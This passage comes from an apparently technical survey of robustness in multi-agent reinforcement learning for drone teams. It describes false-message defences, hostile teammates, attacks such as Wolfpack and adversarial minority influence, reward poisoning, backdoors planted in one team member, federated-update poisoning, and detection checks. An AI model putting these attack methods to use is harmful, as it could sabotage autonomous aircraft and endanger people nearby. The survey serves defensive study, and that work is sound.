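For continuous actions, the paper's condition is

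choose(N − 1 − c, k) > ½ × choose(N − 1, k)

where N is the number of drones, c is the number of false messages, and choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. A solution exists only if fewer than half of the messages are false. A team of three can't meet the condition even for one false message. Four drones can if k is 1, and using pairs takes at least six drones.

When the condition holds, each number in the drone's command lies between the lowest and highest values that clean sets of messages propose. A value in this range is usually safe for a speed, since 9 m/s is probably safe if both 8 and 10 are, but it may not be for a direction. Suppose an obstacle lies ahead, five clean pairs propose moving left at 1 m/s, and five propose moving right at 1 m/s. If the five pairs with the false message propose no sideways movement, the median is zero and the drone flies towards the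 obstacle.

For actions from a list, a clean majority is not sufficient, because the clean pairs may split their votes. The winning action must have more votes than there are sets containing a false message:

winning votes > choose(N − 1, k) − choose(N − 1 − c, k)

In the example, the winning action needs at least 6 of the 15 votes, which ensures that at least one clean pair supports it. The guarantee requires only one, so an action could win with five votes from pairs containing the false message and one from a clean pair. If the conditions hold at every step of a flight, the return is no lower than the policy's worst possible return with randomly chosen true messages, but that worst case may include a crash.

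Sun and colleagues tested the method with 9 agents collecting food and 10 agents managing stock, using pairs of messages. With one or two false messages, the reward stayed close to its normal level even against a learned attack. With three false messages, the guarantee no longer applies, but the reward was still higher than the undefended policy's. The method needs a modest amount of computation, with 36 runs of the network per step for a team of 10. A drone can reduce this by sampling fewer pairs, which weakens the guarantee.

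The larger drawback is that the method can discard useful information. It assumes that true messages overlap enough to suggest similar actions. Suppose only one of six teammates can see an aircraft approaching from behind a building. Its warning appears in 5 of the 15 pairs, and the other 10 can outvote it, because the vote can't distinguish a true warning from a false one when only one teammate sends it.

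Jamming also weakens the guarantee. If two of the five true messages fail to arrive, the drone is left with three true messages and one false one, and only 3 of the 6 pairs are clean. The drone should therefore check the condition against the messages it has received. It must also count messages from honest drones that repeat false information as false, because one compromised sender can corrupt several messages when its teammates relay what it says.

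### Flying without messages

A team that doesn't communicate has no messages to forge or jam, so avoiding communication can be the better choice even when it normally helps. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, undefended agents under strong attack sometimes did worse than an agent that had never used messages.

Suppose a team succeeds in 90% of flights with good messages and 40% with bad ones, while a team that sends no messages succeeds in 75%. The communicating team succeeds more often overall as long as fewer than 30% of flights have bad messages. These rates are invented, but a designer can measure all three in simulation. An attacker makes the comparison less reliable because they may target the flights where failure would do the most harm.

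Drones that can't communicate lose any coordination that depends on information their sensors can't provide. A drone can't warn a teammate about an obstacle around a corner, agree on who enters a narrow passage first or report that it has already searched a room. Fixed priorities, separate altitudes or search areas assigned before take-off can replace some of this coordination, but they work less well when the surroundings change. No substitute would help Wu and colleagues' capturing robots, which could find their prey only through messages.

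Between these options, a designer can limit what a message can change. Messages might help choose a route or a search area, while a separate controller that uses only the drone's own sensors can override them to avoid collisions. A false message could then waste time and battery, but it couldn't by itself make the drone fly into something its sensors detect.

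## Faulty and hostile team members

A separate collision-avoidance controller limits the harm that a teammate's messages can do. A teammate can also do harm by how it flies, even in a team that exchanges no messages. Its motor may fail, its software may hang, or an adversary may take over its controls. The other drones then have to fly with a teammate that behaves unlike any they trained with.

### From a missing drone to a hostile one

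The table lists four cases, roughly from mild to severe:

| Behaviour of the bad drone | What the others have to deal with |
|---|---|
| It vanishes, for example by crashing | Its work remains undone, and any input that described it is empty or out of date |
| It stalls in mid-air | It is also an obstacle, and a team trained with a synchronisation reward may wait for it |
| It acts at random | They can't predict where it will be |
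| An adversary steers it | Its movements provoke their worst reactions |

Which fault harms the team more depends on where it happens. A drone that stalls in a narrow corridor can block the whole team, while one that crashes there may leave the corridor clear.

Ordinary training does not prepare a team for any of these cases, because the training flights contain only situations that the team's own policies produce. If each drone still takes a random action on 5% of steps late in training to explore, its teammates often encounter a single odd move, but the chance that 20 given steps in a row are all random is 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. Early in training, drones do act randomly for long periods, but their teammates are then just as unskilled. A shared policy makes this problem worse, because copies of one network are always equally skilled, so a competent drone never practises with an incompetent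 one.

Losing a useful member also harms a team in itself, and this loss accounted for most of the damage in the StarCraft tests by Lin and colleagues. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) reports that one hostile unit makes the usual StarCraft tasks unsolvable, so its experiments give the team extra units. In one task, four units face three enemies, so if one unit turns hostile, the team still has three sound units. Such tests measure how well the sound agents avoid being misled, but a drone team also needs to be tested on whether it can manage with too few members.

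### Training for a missing drone

Lee and colleagues prepare a team for missing members by hiding its members from one another during training. They use mutual information to decide what to hide. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose two drones meet at a junction, and drone 2 goes left or right with equal probability. If drone 1 always takes the other side, its action reveals drone 2's completely, and the mutual information between their actions is 1 bit. The mutual information falls to about 0.28 bits if drone 1 takes the other side 80% of the time, and to zero if drone 1 ignores drone 2.

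At the start of each training game, the method splits the team into two random groups. It finds the inputs that carry the most information about the other group's actions and sets them to zero. It also sometimes replaces an agent's action with the one that has the least mutual information with the other group's actions. The smaller group has between 0 and K members, with each size equally likely, so if K is 4, the method sets no inputs to zero in a fifth of the games.

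The tests removed one or two random units from StarCraft teams. Most other training methods deteriorated sharply, even those that included attacks. The next table shows how often the team won with one unit missing, for three ways of disturbing the selected inputs in training:

| Disturbance in training | Team of 8 similar units | Mixed team of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs set to zero | 88.4% | 88.7% |
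| Random noise added | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| Gradient-based attack | 38.5% | 77.6% |

Erasing the inputs worked best, probably because a hidden teammate looks much like a missing one. But a hidden teammate still does its share of the work, so the training doesn't fully reproduce the loss of a member. In a drone team, the hidden aircraft would also still be in the air. If training hid it from every sensor, the others would sometimes hit it through no fault of their policy, and the collision penalties might teach them to hover. It would be safer to hide only the data received by radio and leave the scanner readings intact.

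Lee and colleagues did not test aircraft. A first test for a team of eight drones could remove one drone per simulated flight, trying each drone at ten different moments, which takes only 80 flights per layout. Repeating those flights with the drone stopped in place instead of removed would cover stalling. The tester should record near mid-air collisions and arrivals among the other seven drones.

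### One hostile drone misleading the rest

A hostile agent can influence its teammates as well as refuse to help them. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) gave an adversary control of only one agent. The adversary couldn't alter its teammates' observations, so it could influence them only by moving in ways that they would observe and react to. It didn't know their weights or rewards, but it trained in a simulator against the finished team, with access to the full state. It then acted only on its own observations.

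Mutual information between a hostile agent's action and a teammate's next action is an unreliable measure of influence, because the agent can raise it without influencing anyone. Suppose a hostile drone predicts that its teammate is about to turn left and turns left as well. The mutual information is high because the actions match, but the teammate would have turned left anyway. Li and colleagues therefore drop the part of the measure that rewards this imitation. When they put it back in two tasks, the attack did worse in one of them than an older method that had no measure of influence.

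The attack also needs to push teammates in a harmful direction. A second network, which operates only in training, learns which action by each teammate would do the team the most harm in the long run. The hostile agent earns extra reward when its teammates' predicted actions come closer to these targets. For actions from a list, the measure of closeness is

−Σᵤ |p(u) − target(u)|

where p(u) is the predicted probability of action u, and target(u) is 1 for the target action and 0 for the others. Suppose a teammate would turn right with probability 0.7, left with probability 0.2 and hover with probability 0.1, and the target is left. The score is −(0.7 + 0.8 + 0.1) = −1.6. If the hostile drone's approach changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the score rises to −1.0.

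This attack was the strongest of those tested in 10 of 12 simulated tasks, six from StarCraft and six in which agents control the joints of a robot. In a battle of ten units against eleven, the hostile unit's teammates kept moving and shooting, but they split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times and then spread their fire over several targets. Drones that have learned to pass through a junction in turn could mistime their moves in a similar way.

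Li and colleagues also tried the attack on ten small e-puck2 ground robots that had learned to gather in one place. They ran each attack ten times. Under the older attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under the new one, one robot followed it instead of joining the group. The hostile robot's score, based on the distances between robots, was significantly better than under any other attack. This shows that a robot can mislead a physical teammate by movement alone, although most of the group still completed its task.

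### Striking the helpers

Many tests disturb one agent at a time, which lets its teammates learn to compensate. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that also targets the teammates that compensate. It first forces one random agent to take the action with the lowest estimated team value. Over the next few steps (three in the main tests), it does the same to the agents that respond most strongly.

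The attack finds those agents by estimating how the fall in team value would change each agent's action values. It converts the values before and after the change into probabilities and picks the agents with the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Picking the agents nearest to the first victim did less damage. The attack also uses a network to predict the next few states, so it can strike when the team value would fall most.

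Each attack lasted only four steps, and a game typically contained one or two. Even so, the average win rate of teams trained with QMIX fell from 98.7% to 39.4% across six StarCraft maps. The win rate under attack ranged from about 10% on one map to 84% on another. A mixture of attackers that each targeted a single agent reduced the average win rate less, to 69.6%.

The attack assumes an adversary that can take control of different agents at different moments and knows the team's value function. A drone team is unlikely to face such an adversary, but accidents can disturb drones in a similar sequence. A gust might push one drone off course and then hit the two neighbours that are moving out of its way. A test that disturbs only one drone per flight would miss this.

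### Aircraft outside the team

An adversary may be able to harm a team without controlling any of its members. Peng and colleagues trained hostile bystanders, which are agents that share the team's environment but take no part in its task. The bystanders cannot see the team's rewards, so they learn from two visible signs of failure, damage to the team's members and delay to their task. Each bystander observes only part of the situation, so a network with memory estimates these signs from what the bystander has observed so far.

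The bystanders reduced the win rate by 87–96% on four StarCraft maps. In a driving simulator, they reduced success by 80% on a motorway and 40% at an intersection. Peng and colleagues report that the attack worked better with more bystanders and on harder tasks.

Message authentication does not protect a team from a bystander aircraft, because the bystander sends no messages. A rule that drones always give way to bystanders might prevent collisions, but a bystander that stays in the way could still delay the team until its batteries run low. Tests should therefore include bystander aircraft and measure delays as well as collisions.

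### How many bad teammates to train for

The most direct fix is to train the team with a hostile member present, but it is hard to decide which drones, and how many, should be hostile. A team of ten has 10 possible cases if exactly one drone is hostile. If one or more might be, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 cases, and the team gets little practice with each.

M3DDPG, a variant of MADDPG, has each agent assume that all the others act against it, within a small limit. This can make agents too cautious to cooperate, and it doesn't always protect them. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports a StarCraft test in which agents trained with MADDPG or M3DDPG were easily misled. In one game, a hostile unit drew two of its three teammates out of the battle, leaving the third to face three enemies alone.

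### Updating a belief about each teammate

The Bayesian-game method of Li and colleagues lets a drone cooperate with a teammate until it has evidence that something is wrong. Each agent has a hidden type, sound or hostile. Its teammates hold a probability for each type and revise it by Bayes' rule:

P(hostile | e) = P(e | hostile) P(hostile) / [P(e | hostile) P(hostile) + P(e | sound) P(sound)]

where e is the new evidence.

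Suppose drone A initially gives drone B a 5% chance of being hostile. A sound drone fails to give way in 10% of encounters, and a hostile one in 60%. After one failure, the probability that B is hostile is

0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.24

Drone A must choose between a narrow gap that it would share with B and a detour. The gap is worth 10 if B is sound and −20 if B is hostile. The detour is worth 2 in either case:

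| Times B has failed to give way | Probability that B is hostile | Average value of the gap | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 8.5 | Gap |
| 1 | 24% | 2.8 | Gap |
| 2 | 65% | −9.6 | Detour |

A drone that never updated its belief would keep taking the gap, and one that assumed the worst from the start would always take the detour.

The calculation treats the failures as independent evidence. If the same gust kept B from giving way both times, the second failure adds little evidence about B's type, and A would become suspicious too quickly. An adversary can also exploit the rule to keep A's trust, by behaving well until a wrong move would do the most harm.

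Drones can't apply the formula in flight, because it requires knowing how likely each type of teammate is to take each action. Even if all the drones share a policy, so that each one carries its teammates' network, it still lacks their observations. Li and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate the belief from the agent's own history. The simulator assigns the types, so it can supply the correct answers during training. The policy receives the belief as an extra input and trains against a hostile agent that is also learning.

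The tests covered a simple matrix game, a food-collecting task with four agents and a StarCraft battle. Under a worst-case attack, the method came close to the best reward achievable in each task and did as well as a version that was given the true types. It also withstood agents that acted at random, and false observations that were not part of its training.

In theory, updating the belief will eventually do at least as well as keeping the original one, but a drone may collide before it has enough evidence. The model also assumes a single hostile agent whose type is fixed from the start. A drone whose motor fails mid-flight breaks the assumption of a fixed type, and its earlier good behaviour counts as evidence that it is still sound. Before using the method for such faults, a designer should include mid-flight failures in training and measure how long the belief takes to change.

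### Limiting how strongly drones react

The mutual-information method needs no hostile agents in training. It subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r − λI(h; a)

Here h is the agents' past observations and actions, a is their current actions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A failing teammate can affect a drone's decisions only by changing what the drone observes, so a drone that reacts less to its history is harder to mislead. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training on this score raises a lower bound on performance with and without hostile agents.

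The penalty made each round of training only 3–17% longer. In the robot-gathering task, methods that explicitly prepare for hostile agents took 2.5 to 4.5 times as long as this one.

However, the history also contains the obstacles and the goal, and a drone should react strongly to those. In the StarCraft battle used to tune the penalty, values of λ up to 0.0005 improved robustness and slightly improved normal performance. Above that, robustness and performance both collapsed because the agents could no longer use what they observed. The limit depends on the scale of the rewards, so a designer would have to find it again for each task. Penalising only the reactions to teammates might preserve obstacle avoidance, but drones also have to react to teammates to avoid hitting them.

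*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* also reports a trial with ten e-puck2 robots, one of them hostile, in a two-metre square arena. The paper's method achieved an average reward 14.29% higher than the best alternative. In the recorded runs, the other nine robots gathered without being led away, whereas at least one robot was led away under every other method.

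In simulation, the trained robots sometimes chased a hostile robot that ran away, although they had learned only to gather. The paper presents this as an emergent skill. The same behavior could be a weakness in a drone team, because a hostile drone could control where the group goes by fleeing.

### The cost when every drone is sound

A team that relies less on its members might cooperate less well when nothing is wrong. The Wolfpack experiments by Lee and colleagues allow a direct comparison, since they tested every team with and without attacks. The last column is calculated from the other two. It gives the share of games that would have to include a Wolfpack attack before the training won more games overall than ordinary QMIX:

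| Training | Games won, no attack | Games won, Wolfpack attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 39.4% | – |
| Random attacks | 99.3% | 63.5% | None |
| One learned attacker (RARL) | 92.5% | 52.5% | 32% |
| Several learned attackers (RAP) | 94.7% | 58.5% | 17% |
| Varied attacks on single agents (ROMANCE) | 97.0% | 59.1% | 8% |
| Wolfpack attacks (WALL) | 99.4% | 93.4% | None |

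Robust training can have drawbacks, but it doesn't have to. Training with random attacks is the easiest method to add, and it protected better against the Wolfpack attack than RARL, RAP or ROMANCE did. WALL scored 93.4% against the kind of attack it trained on, although the attackers in the test were new. It also did best against random and single-agent attacks, but it did much worse in later tests by Lee and colleagues, where the attack hid teammates from one another.

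RARL's performance loss seems to come mainly from failed training runs. On one map, its five runs averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 33.7 points. Four runs at about 99% and one at 24% would produce almost exactly those figures. A designer who trains several teams and discards the bad ones might avoid much of this loss.

The other repairs also do little harm to a sound team's performance when applied at moderate strength. The Bayesian-game method performed about as well as MAPPO when all the agents were sound. In a version of StarCraft with random starting positions and team compositions, interaction-breaking training did better than the alternatives when there was no attack. Performance fell when training was too harsh, for example when too many agents were attacked at once. A designer can therefore increase the disturbance in stages and stop when a sound team's performance begins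 to fall.

Ordinary QMIX already won nearly every game, so a team could lose some coordination and still win. These results therefore don't show that drones can gain robustness without losing performance. Flight time and the distance between drones would reveal declines in coordination too small to change the win rate.

The trained teams also became robust partly because their members helped one another more. After interaction-breaking training, a healthy unit moved forward to take the place of a weakened one. Drones can do this only if they have spare capacity, including battery capacity, however good their policy is. If eight drones share an inspection equally and one fails at take-off, each of the others has to do 14% more work. In a team of three, the two remaining drones would each have to do 50% more.

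## Tampering with the training itself

Every repair described so far depends on the simulator computing rewards from the drones' true positions and on the drones receiving the weights that the algorithm produced. If an adversary interferes with this process, the damage stays in the weights after the interference stops and affects every drone that shares the policy.

Suppose four drones share a policy and produce 400 training examples per round, most with advantages of magnitude about 1. If one altered reward gives a single example an advantage of 100, that example affects the weights about as much as 100 ordinary ones. Many PPO programs rescale the advantages in each round, but this doesn't reduce the altered example's relative influence, because it shrinks all the advantages by the same factor. If the altered number is a team reward, it distorts one example for each of the four drones.

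Tampering can take three forms:

| Form | What the adversary changes | How the team flies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward poisoning | The scores given during training or stored in a dataset | Badly, or in a way the adversary prefers, on every flight |
| Backdoor | Some of the training examples, often both observations and rewards | Normally, until a chosen trigger appears |
| False updates | What one participant sends when several train together | Either of the above |

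### Altered rewards

An adversary can harm training by altering only the high rewards. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) studies such an attack on a radio network with one learning agent, and assumes the adversary knows the environment and the learning algorithm. Whenever the agent is doing well, the adversary reverses the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1. Shrinking every reward by the same factor would leave the best behaviour unchanged, but shrinking only the high ones can make a worse behaviour score higher than a better one. If a safe detour earns 10, a risky shortcut earns 4, and the adversary multiplies only rewards above 6 by 0.3, the detour's reward falls to 3 and training favours the shortcut.

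*Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes a case with a team reward. Up to ten simulated four-legged robots learn to walk to a target, earning at most 1 point per step and 1 more for touching the target. The adversary adds a cube that gives every robot 100 points when any one of them touches it, so a single touch is worth at least 100 steps of walking to each robot. The adversary also needs access to the program that computes the score, because an object in the arena cannot add reward by itself, although the paper presents the attack as physically realisable. The paper does not yet contain measured results.

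Other attacks target offline learning, in which agents learn from a fixed set of recorded flights or games. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows why a team can be cheaper to poison than the same number of separate learners. In its example, the adversary wants both agents to take action 1. Each cell gives agent 1's reward, then agent 2's:

| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
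|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Agent 1 takes action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent already earns one point more from action 1 whatever its teammate does, so the adversary doesn't have to change any rewards. An attack designed for single learners would still alter at least one reward for each agent, because it ignores the teammate's actions. Without those actions, agent 1's data contain rewards of 3 and 1 for action 1, and 2 and 0 for action 2, and these ranges overlap. An estimate based on single-agent attacks can therefore overstate how much tampering a team would withstand.

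The adversary may not need to tamper with every agent's rewards. *Single-agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, a 2025 conference paper, proves that altering the payoffs one agent observes can keep the group from settling on its equilibrium. The total alteration grows more slowly than the length of training, so longer training needs less alteration per step. If the total grew with the square root, for example, 100 steps would need 10 units (0.1 per step), and 10,000 steps would need 100 (0.01 per step). The paper also finds that algorithms that converge faster tolerate less tampering.

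These proofs cover strongly monotone games, which have exactly one equilibrium, but drone teams with neural policies are not guaranteed to have only one. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterises when reward poisoning is possible in linear Markov decision processes, which are also much simpler than drone navigation.

### Backdoors in cooperative teams

Poisoned rewards often make a team visibly worse, so ordinary tests have a better chance of revealing them than of revealing a backdoor.

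*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts a backdoor in just one member of a trained team. The attacker is either a project member or an outside contractor who trains the policies, and can alter some of the training observations and rewards but not the network's structure. The attacker retrains that one agent while the others keep their original weights, and the trigger appears in only 2–5% of the training games.

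After the trigger, the agent misbehaves for a limited time, 20 or 40 steps in the tests. One part of its altered reward is for bringing its teammates into situations like the worst ones recorded, and the other is for changing their next actions.

The table gives the share of games won on three StarCraft maps, with teams of three, five and eight units:

| Training algorithm | No backdoor | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, trigger |
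|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 95–97% | 94–96% | 0–4% |
| QMIX | 96–98% | 93–95% | 0–5% |
| MAPPO | 98% | 91–94% | 13–18% |

As in the false-observation tests on StarCraft, part of this damage probably comes from losing a useful unit. But the choice of reward also matters, because making teammates act differently was not enough by itself to cause most of the damage. When the reward included only the part about teammates' next actions, the trigger reduced the win rate by 16%, compared with 97% when it included both parts.

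Fang and colleagues also tested a task in which eight agents chase ten evaders. In this task, the trigger mainly delayed captures, which may be closer to what a drone team would experience than a lost battle.

Two detectors that look for unusual patterns inside the network could not separate triggered examples from clean ones. A third, BIRD, which searches for inputs that cause a sudden fall in reward, found the backdoor in only two of nine teams. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the delay between the trigger and the harmful behaviour.

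Other attacks assume different access. Fang and colleagues describe two from 2023:

- MARNet requires access to the whole team's training. It changes the team reward and guides the agents' choice of actions, so that every agent carries the backdoor and acts harmfully as soon as it observes the trigger.
- One4All changes the training of one agent, which then takes a specified action when the trigger appears and makes the team's task fail.

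In *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026), one hostile agent activates backdoors in its teammates by learning to move in ways that affect what they observe.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes an attack in which the adversary supplies an agent that the victim trains alongside. The agent behaves so that the victim is rewarded for responding badly to certain actions, and the adversary needs no access to the victim's private training information. The paper reports that this works as well as earlier attacks that had more access. A drone developer who downloads ready-made policies to simulate other air traffic would be exposed to a similar attack.

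### Averaging updates from several participants

Federated training lets several drone operators train one policy without sharing their flight records. Each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends only the changes to the weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result to everyone. Each participant can therefore directly alter everyone else's policy. *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack that exploits this and reports that the attack was more effective than the baseline attacks.

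Suppose five participants send these updates for one weight:

1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, −50

The mean is −46/5 = −9.2, so one false update reverses the direction that the other four agree on. The sender could produce any other mean, such as 3 by sending 15 − 4 = 11. Changing the participants' fixed weights in the average doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough false value can still outweigh the rest.

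The median is 1.0, and would be even if the false update were −50,000. Another rule, Krum, selects the update closest to a set number of its neighbours. With one suspected false participant among five, it compares each update with its two nearest neighbours and also selects 1.0.

A network has many weights, and taking the median of each one separately can discard what the participants learned. If three participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), all three medians are zero. The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

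y\* = arg min over y of Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − y‖

In this example it is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which keeps something from each participant.

### A Byzantine-resilient method for drones

*Robust Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for UAV Systems* (2023) applies the geometric median, a Byzantine-resilient method, to multi-drone navigation. Byzantine-resilient methods still work when some participants send false data, which in this paper means false position reports exchanged during learning rather than false weight updates. The method matters when drones learn from each other's reports, but not when they train in a trusted simulator, which already has every drone's position.

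At each step, the method does three things:

1. It estimates the number of hostile drones, β, from the team's rewards and penalties. Low rewards and many penalties raise the estimate.
2. It leaves out that number of suspected drones and takes the geometric median of the remaining reports.
3. Each drone combines the result with its own observation, which gets a weight of (1 + β)/N in a team of N. With nine drones, this weight is 1/9 if none is suspect and 4/9 if three are.

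The guarantee concerns the geometric median. If no more than a share α of the reports are farther than r from the true position, and α is below one half, then

error of the median ≤ r × (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

Suppose there are nine reports and the honest ones are within 1 m of the truth. With three false reports, the median is at most 1.16 m from the truth, however extreme the false reports are. With four, the limit is 1.67 m, and with five there is no limit. The formula holds even if the hostile drones coordinate their reports, although the study assumes they act independently and tests only that case.

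The formula does not cover the estimate of β. An untrained team collides often without any attack, so the method may flag honest drones. If a team of nine had three hostile drones and the method removed three honest ones, half the remaining reports would be false and the guarantee would no longer apply. The formula limits only the error in a position estimate, so it doesn't guarantee that the learned policy is safe.

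The main test used nine simulated drones that had to cover nine landmarks in two dimensions. Three of them sent false positions:

| Method | Average reward over 5,000 training episodes |
|---|---|
| Resilient method | −48 |
| A2C | −74 |
| DDPG | −100 |
| MADDPG | −121 |

The abstract's claim of up to 60% better performance refers to the improvement from −121 to −48. The percentage means little, because adding a constant to every reward would change it. The more useful result is that the resilient method's learning curve under attack stayed close to the curve without an attack.

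A simple check for impossible positions would probably have removed most of the false reports in this attack, but none of the competing methods had any defence. The errors in the reports were drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 1,000. A drone with a top speed of 1 unit per step covers at most 25 units in a 25-step episode, and about 98% of the errors would be larger than that. In a further test with errors of various sizes, the smallest averaging zero, the resilient method kept its reward at about −15, while the baseline's fell to between −81 and −159.

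Another test varied the number of hostile drones in a team of five. Without an attack, the baseline's reward was −17:

| Hostile drones | Baseline | Resilient method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −72 | −17 |
| 2 | −85 | −17 |
| 3 | −59 | No advantage over the baseline |

The theory predicts the failure with three hostile drones. The study measures only reward, so it doesn't show how many drones collided or reached their landmarks.

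### When robust averaging fails

The median fails when false participants form a majority. If three of the five updates in the earlier example were −50, the median would be −50. An adversary might create such a majority by registering several false participants, so the server needs a way to confirm each participant's identity.

Taking the median can also fail when honest participants differ too much. Suppose three operators fly over open fields and send updates of −0.1, 0.0 and 0.1, while two fly in narrow streets and send 2.0 and 2.1. The median is 0.1, so the shared policy learns almost nothing from the streets. Rare but valuable experience is suppressed just as an attack would be. Training separate policies for the two settings would avoid this, but each group would then have fewer honest participants to outweigh an attacker.

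A small bias in every round is harder to stop than one large false value. Suppose the honest updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which have a median of 1.05. A false update of 0.9 looks ordinary and lowers the median to 1.0. If this happened in 1,000 rounds, the total shortfall would be 50. Honest updates in later rounds may correct some of it, but only if the error shows up in the participants' own data.

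Participants can also divide an attack among themselves. In *Cooperative Backdoor Attack In Decentralized Reinforcement Learning With Theoretical Guarantee*, each hostile participant shares a policy that contains one part of a backdoor. An honest agent that learns from all of these policies ends up with the complete backdoor. Checking each policy separately could miss the backdoor.

### What a trainer can check

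A trainer can start by checking where the data and weights came from. Recomputing stored rewards with a trusted copy of the scoring program would expose altered scores, provided the stored positions and actions are genuine. Limiting the reward per step is even simpler. In the walking-robot example, no legitimate step earns more than 2 points, so a reward of 100 should stop the training.

If all the drones are supposed to carry the same policy, their weight files should be identical. Comparing the files' cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from their contents, would reveal a backdoor added to one drone, but not tampering that happened before the weights were copied to the team.

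Tests on flights not used in training can find poisoning that makes the team fly badly in general, but they are much worse at finding backdoors. On the eight-unit map, the backdoor in the VDN team lowered the normal win rate from 95.6% to 93.7%. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take about 2,200 games with each version, and a customer who receives only the altered version has nothing to compare it with. The trigger may also never appear during testing. If it appeared by chance in one flight out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 flights would have only a 1% chance of including it.

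A trainer can also look for situations where the policy disagrees with a second one trained separately, ideally by different people on different data. Many disagreements will be innocent. For example, one policy may pass oncoming drones on the left and the other on the right.

Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*, tested a comparison of this kind. Their model, which did not use reinforcement learning, used drones' positions to predict which ones should work together. Poisoning 40% of the training data reduced its accuracy from 91% to 63%. They then used 100 examples to compare how much each input contributed to the clean and poisoned models' predictions. The contributions differed by a statistically significant amount at 30% and 40% poisoning but not at 20% (p = 0.26), although they write in the abstract that the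 effects become identifiable at 10%.

Even a trainer who does all of this cannot rule out tampering. Wu et al. (2022), in *Model and Method*, altered the choice of actions during training so slightly that the other agents could not distinguish the changes from normal exploration, yet the changes significantly damaged the team's learning. Two separately trained policies can agree because both were trained on the same altered dataset or with the same altered scoring program. Held-out flights and policy comparisons will not reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appears in the situations the trainer examines.

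## Moving to real aircraft and deciding whether the team may fly

A policy that hasn't been tampered with can still fail outside the simulator, because it has learned the simulator's physics. If the simulated motors respond instantly, the policy learns to depend on that. Moving to hardware therefore requires separate preparation and separate evidence that the policy works.

### What the simulator leaves out

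*Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) compares a simulator that takes little compute and treats each drone as a moving point with a detailed one that models a rigid body. The point simulator leaves out air drag, rotational inertia and gyroscopic effects from the rotors. A real quadrotor has to tilt before it can move sideways, which takes time. A policy trained in the point simulator has learned to control a drone that responds faster, so it over-corrects when the real response is late.

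Flying in a team adds another difference, because each drone pushes air downwards and can disturb another that passes below it. Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left this downwash out of their simulator. Their real drones still recovered from it, but they were tiny Crazyflies, and the result may not carry over to heavier aircraft.

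A drone's battery voltage falls during a flight, so the same motor command turns the rotors more slowly. Thrust grows roughly with the square of rotor speed, so a 10% drop in speed reduces thrust by about 19%. A policy that commands the rotors directly and was trained only with a full battery may let the drone sink towards the end of a flight.

Sensor errors can cause the largest difference between simulation and real flight. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single drone recovered from falls in both, but the distance it drifted differed more between them than any other measure. The paper attributes this mainly to the optical-flow sensor, which estimates motion from the apparent movement of the ground.

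In a team, such errors can make the aircraft drift toward each other. *Decentralized Real-Time Planning for Multi-UAV Cooperative Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) describes drones that could carry a load together in simulation but moved steadily closer to each other in real flights. The main cause was noise in the load's estimated position, which was absent from the policies' training. The experiment worked once the load's position was measured with motion capture, a system of fixed cameras that tracks markers on each object. This removed the error but did not train the drones to tolerate it.

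### Preparing the policy for the difference

Designers usually prepare a policy for real aircraft through domain randomisation. They randomly vary the aircraft's mass, motor strength, delays and sensor noise for each simulated flight, so the policy has to work across a range of possible aircraft. Batra and colleagues simulated slow motors, uneven thrust and noisy position estimates, with noise levels estimated from real quadrotors. Chiu and colleagues disturbed the dynamics, observations and actions because they had no precise model of each individual drone.

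Randomisation helps only with the quantities the designer varies, and too much can ruin training. When Chiu and colleagues widened the range of simulated collision effects, whole-team success on the corridor task fell from 88% to 2%. Measuring the real aircraft first allows narrower ranges. *E2E-Fly* (2026) combines such measurements with delay compensation, randomisation and noise modelling, and reports a close match between a single drone's simulated and real responses.

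Mednikov and Gal correct the cheap simulator directly. They fly one drone in the detailed simulator and calculate the acceleration that the cheap one is missing at each step:

missing acceleration ≈ (next velocity in detailed simulator − next velocity in cheap simulator)/Δt

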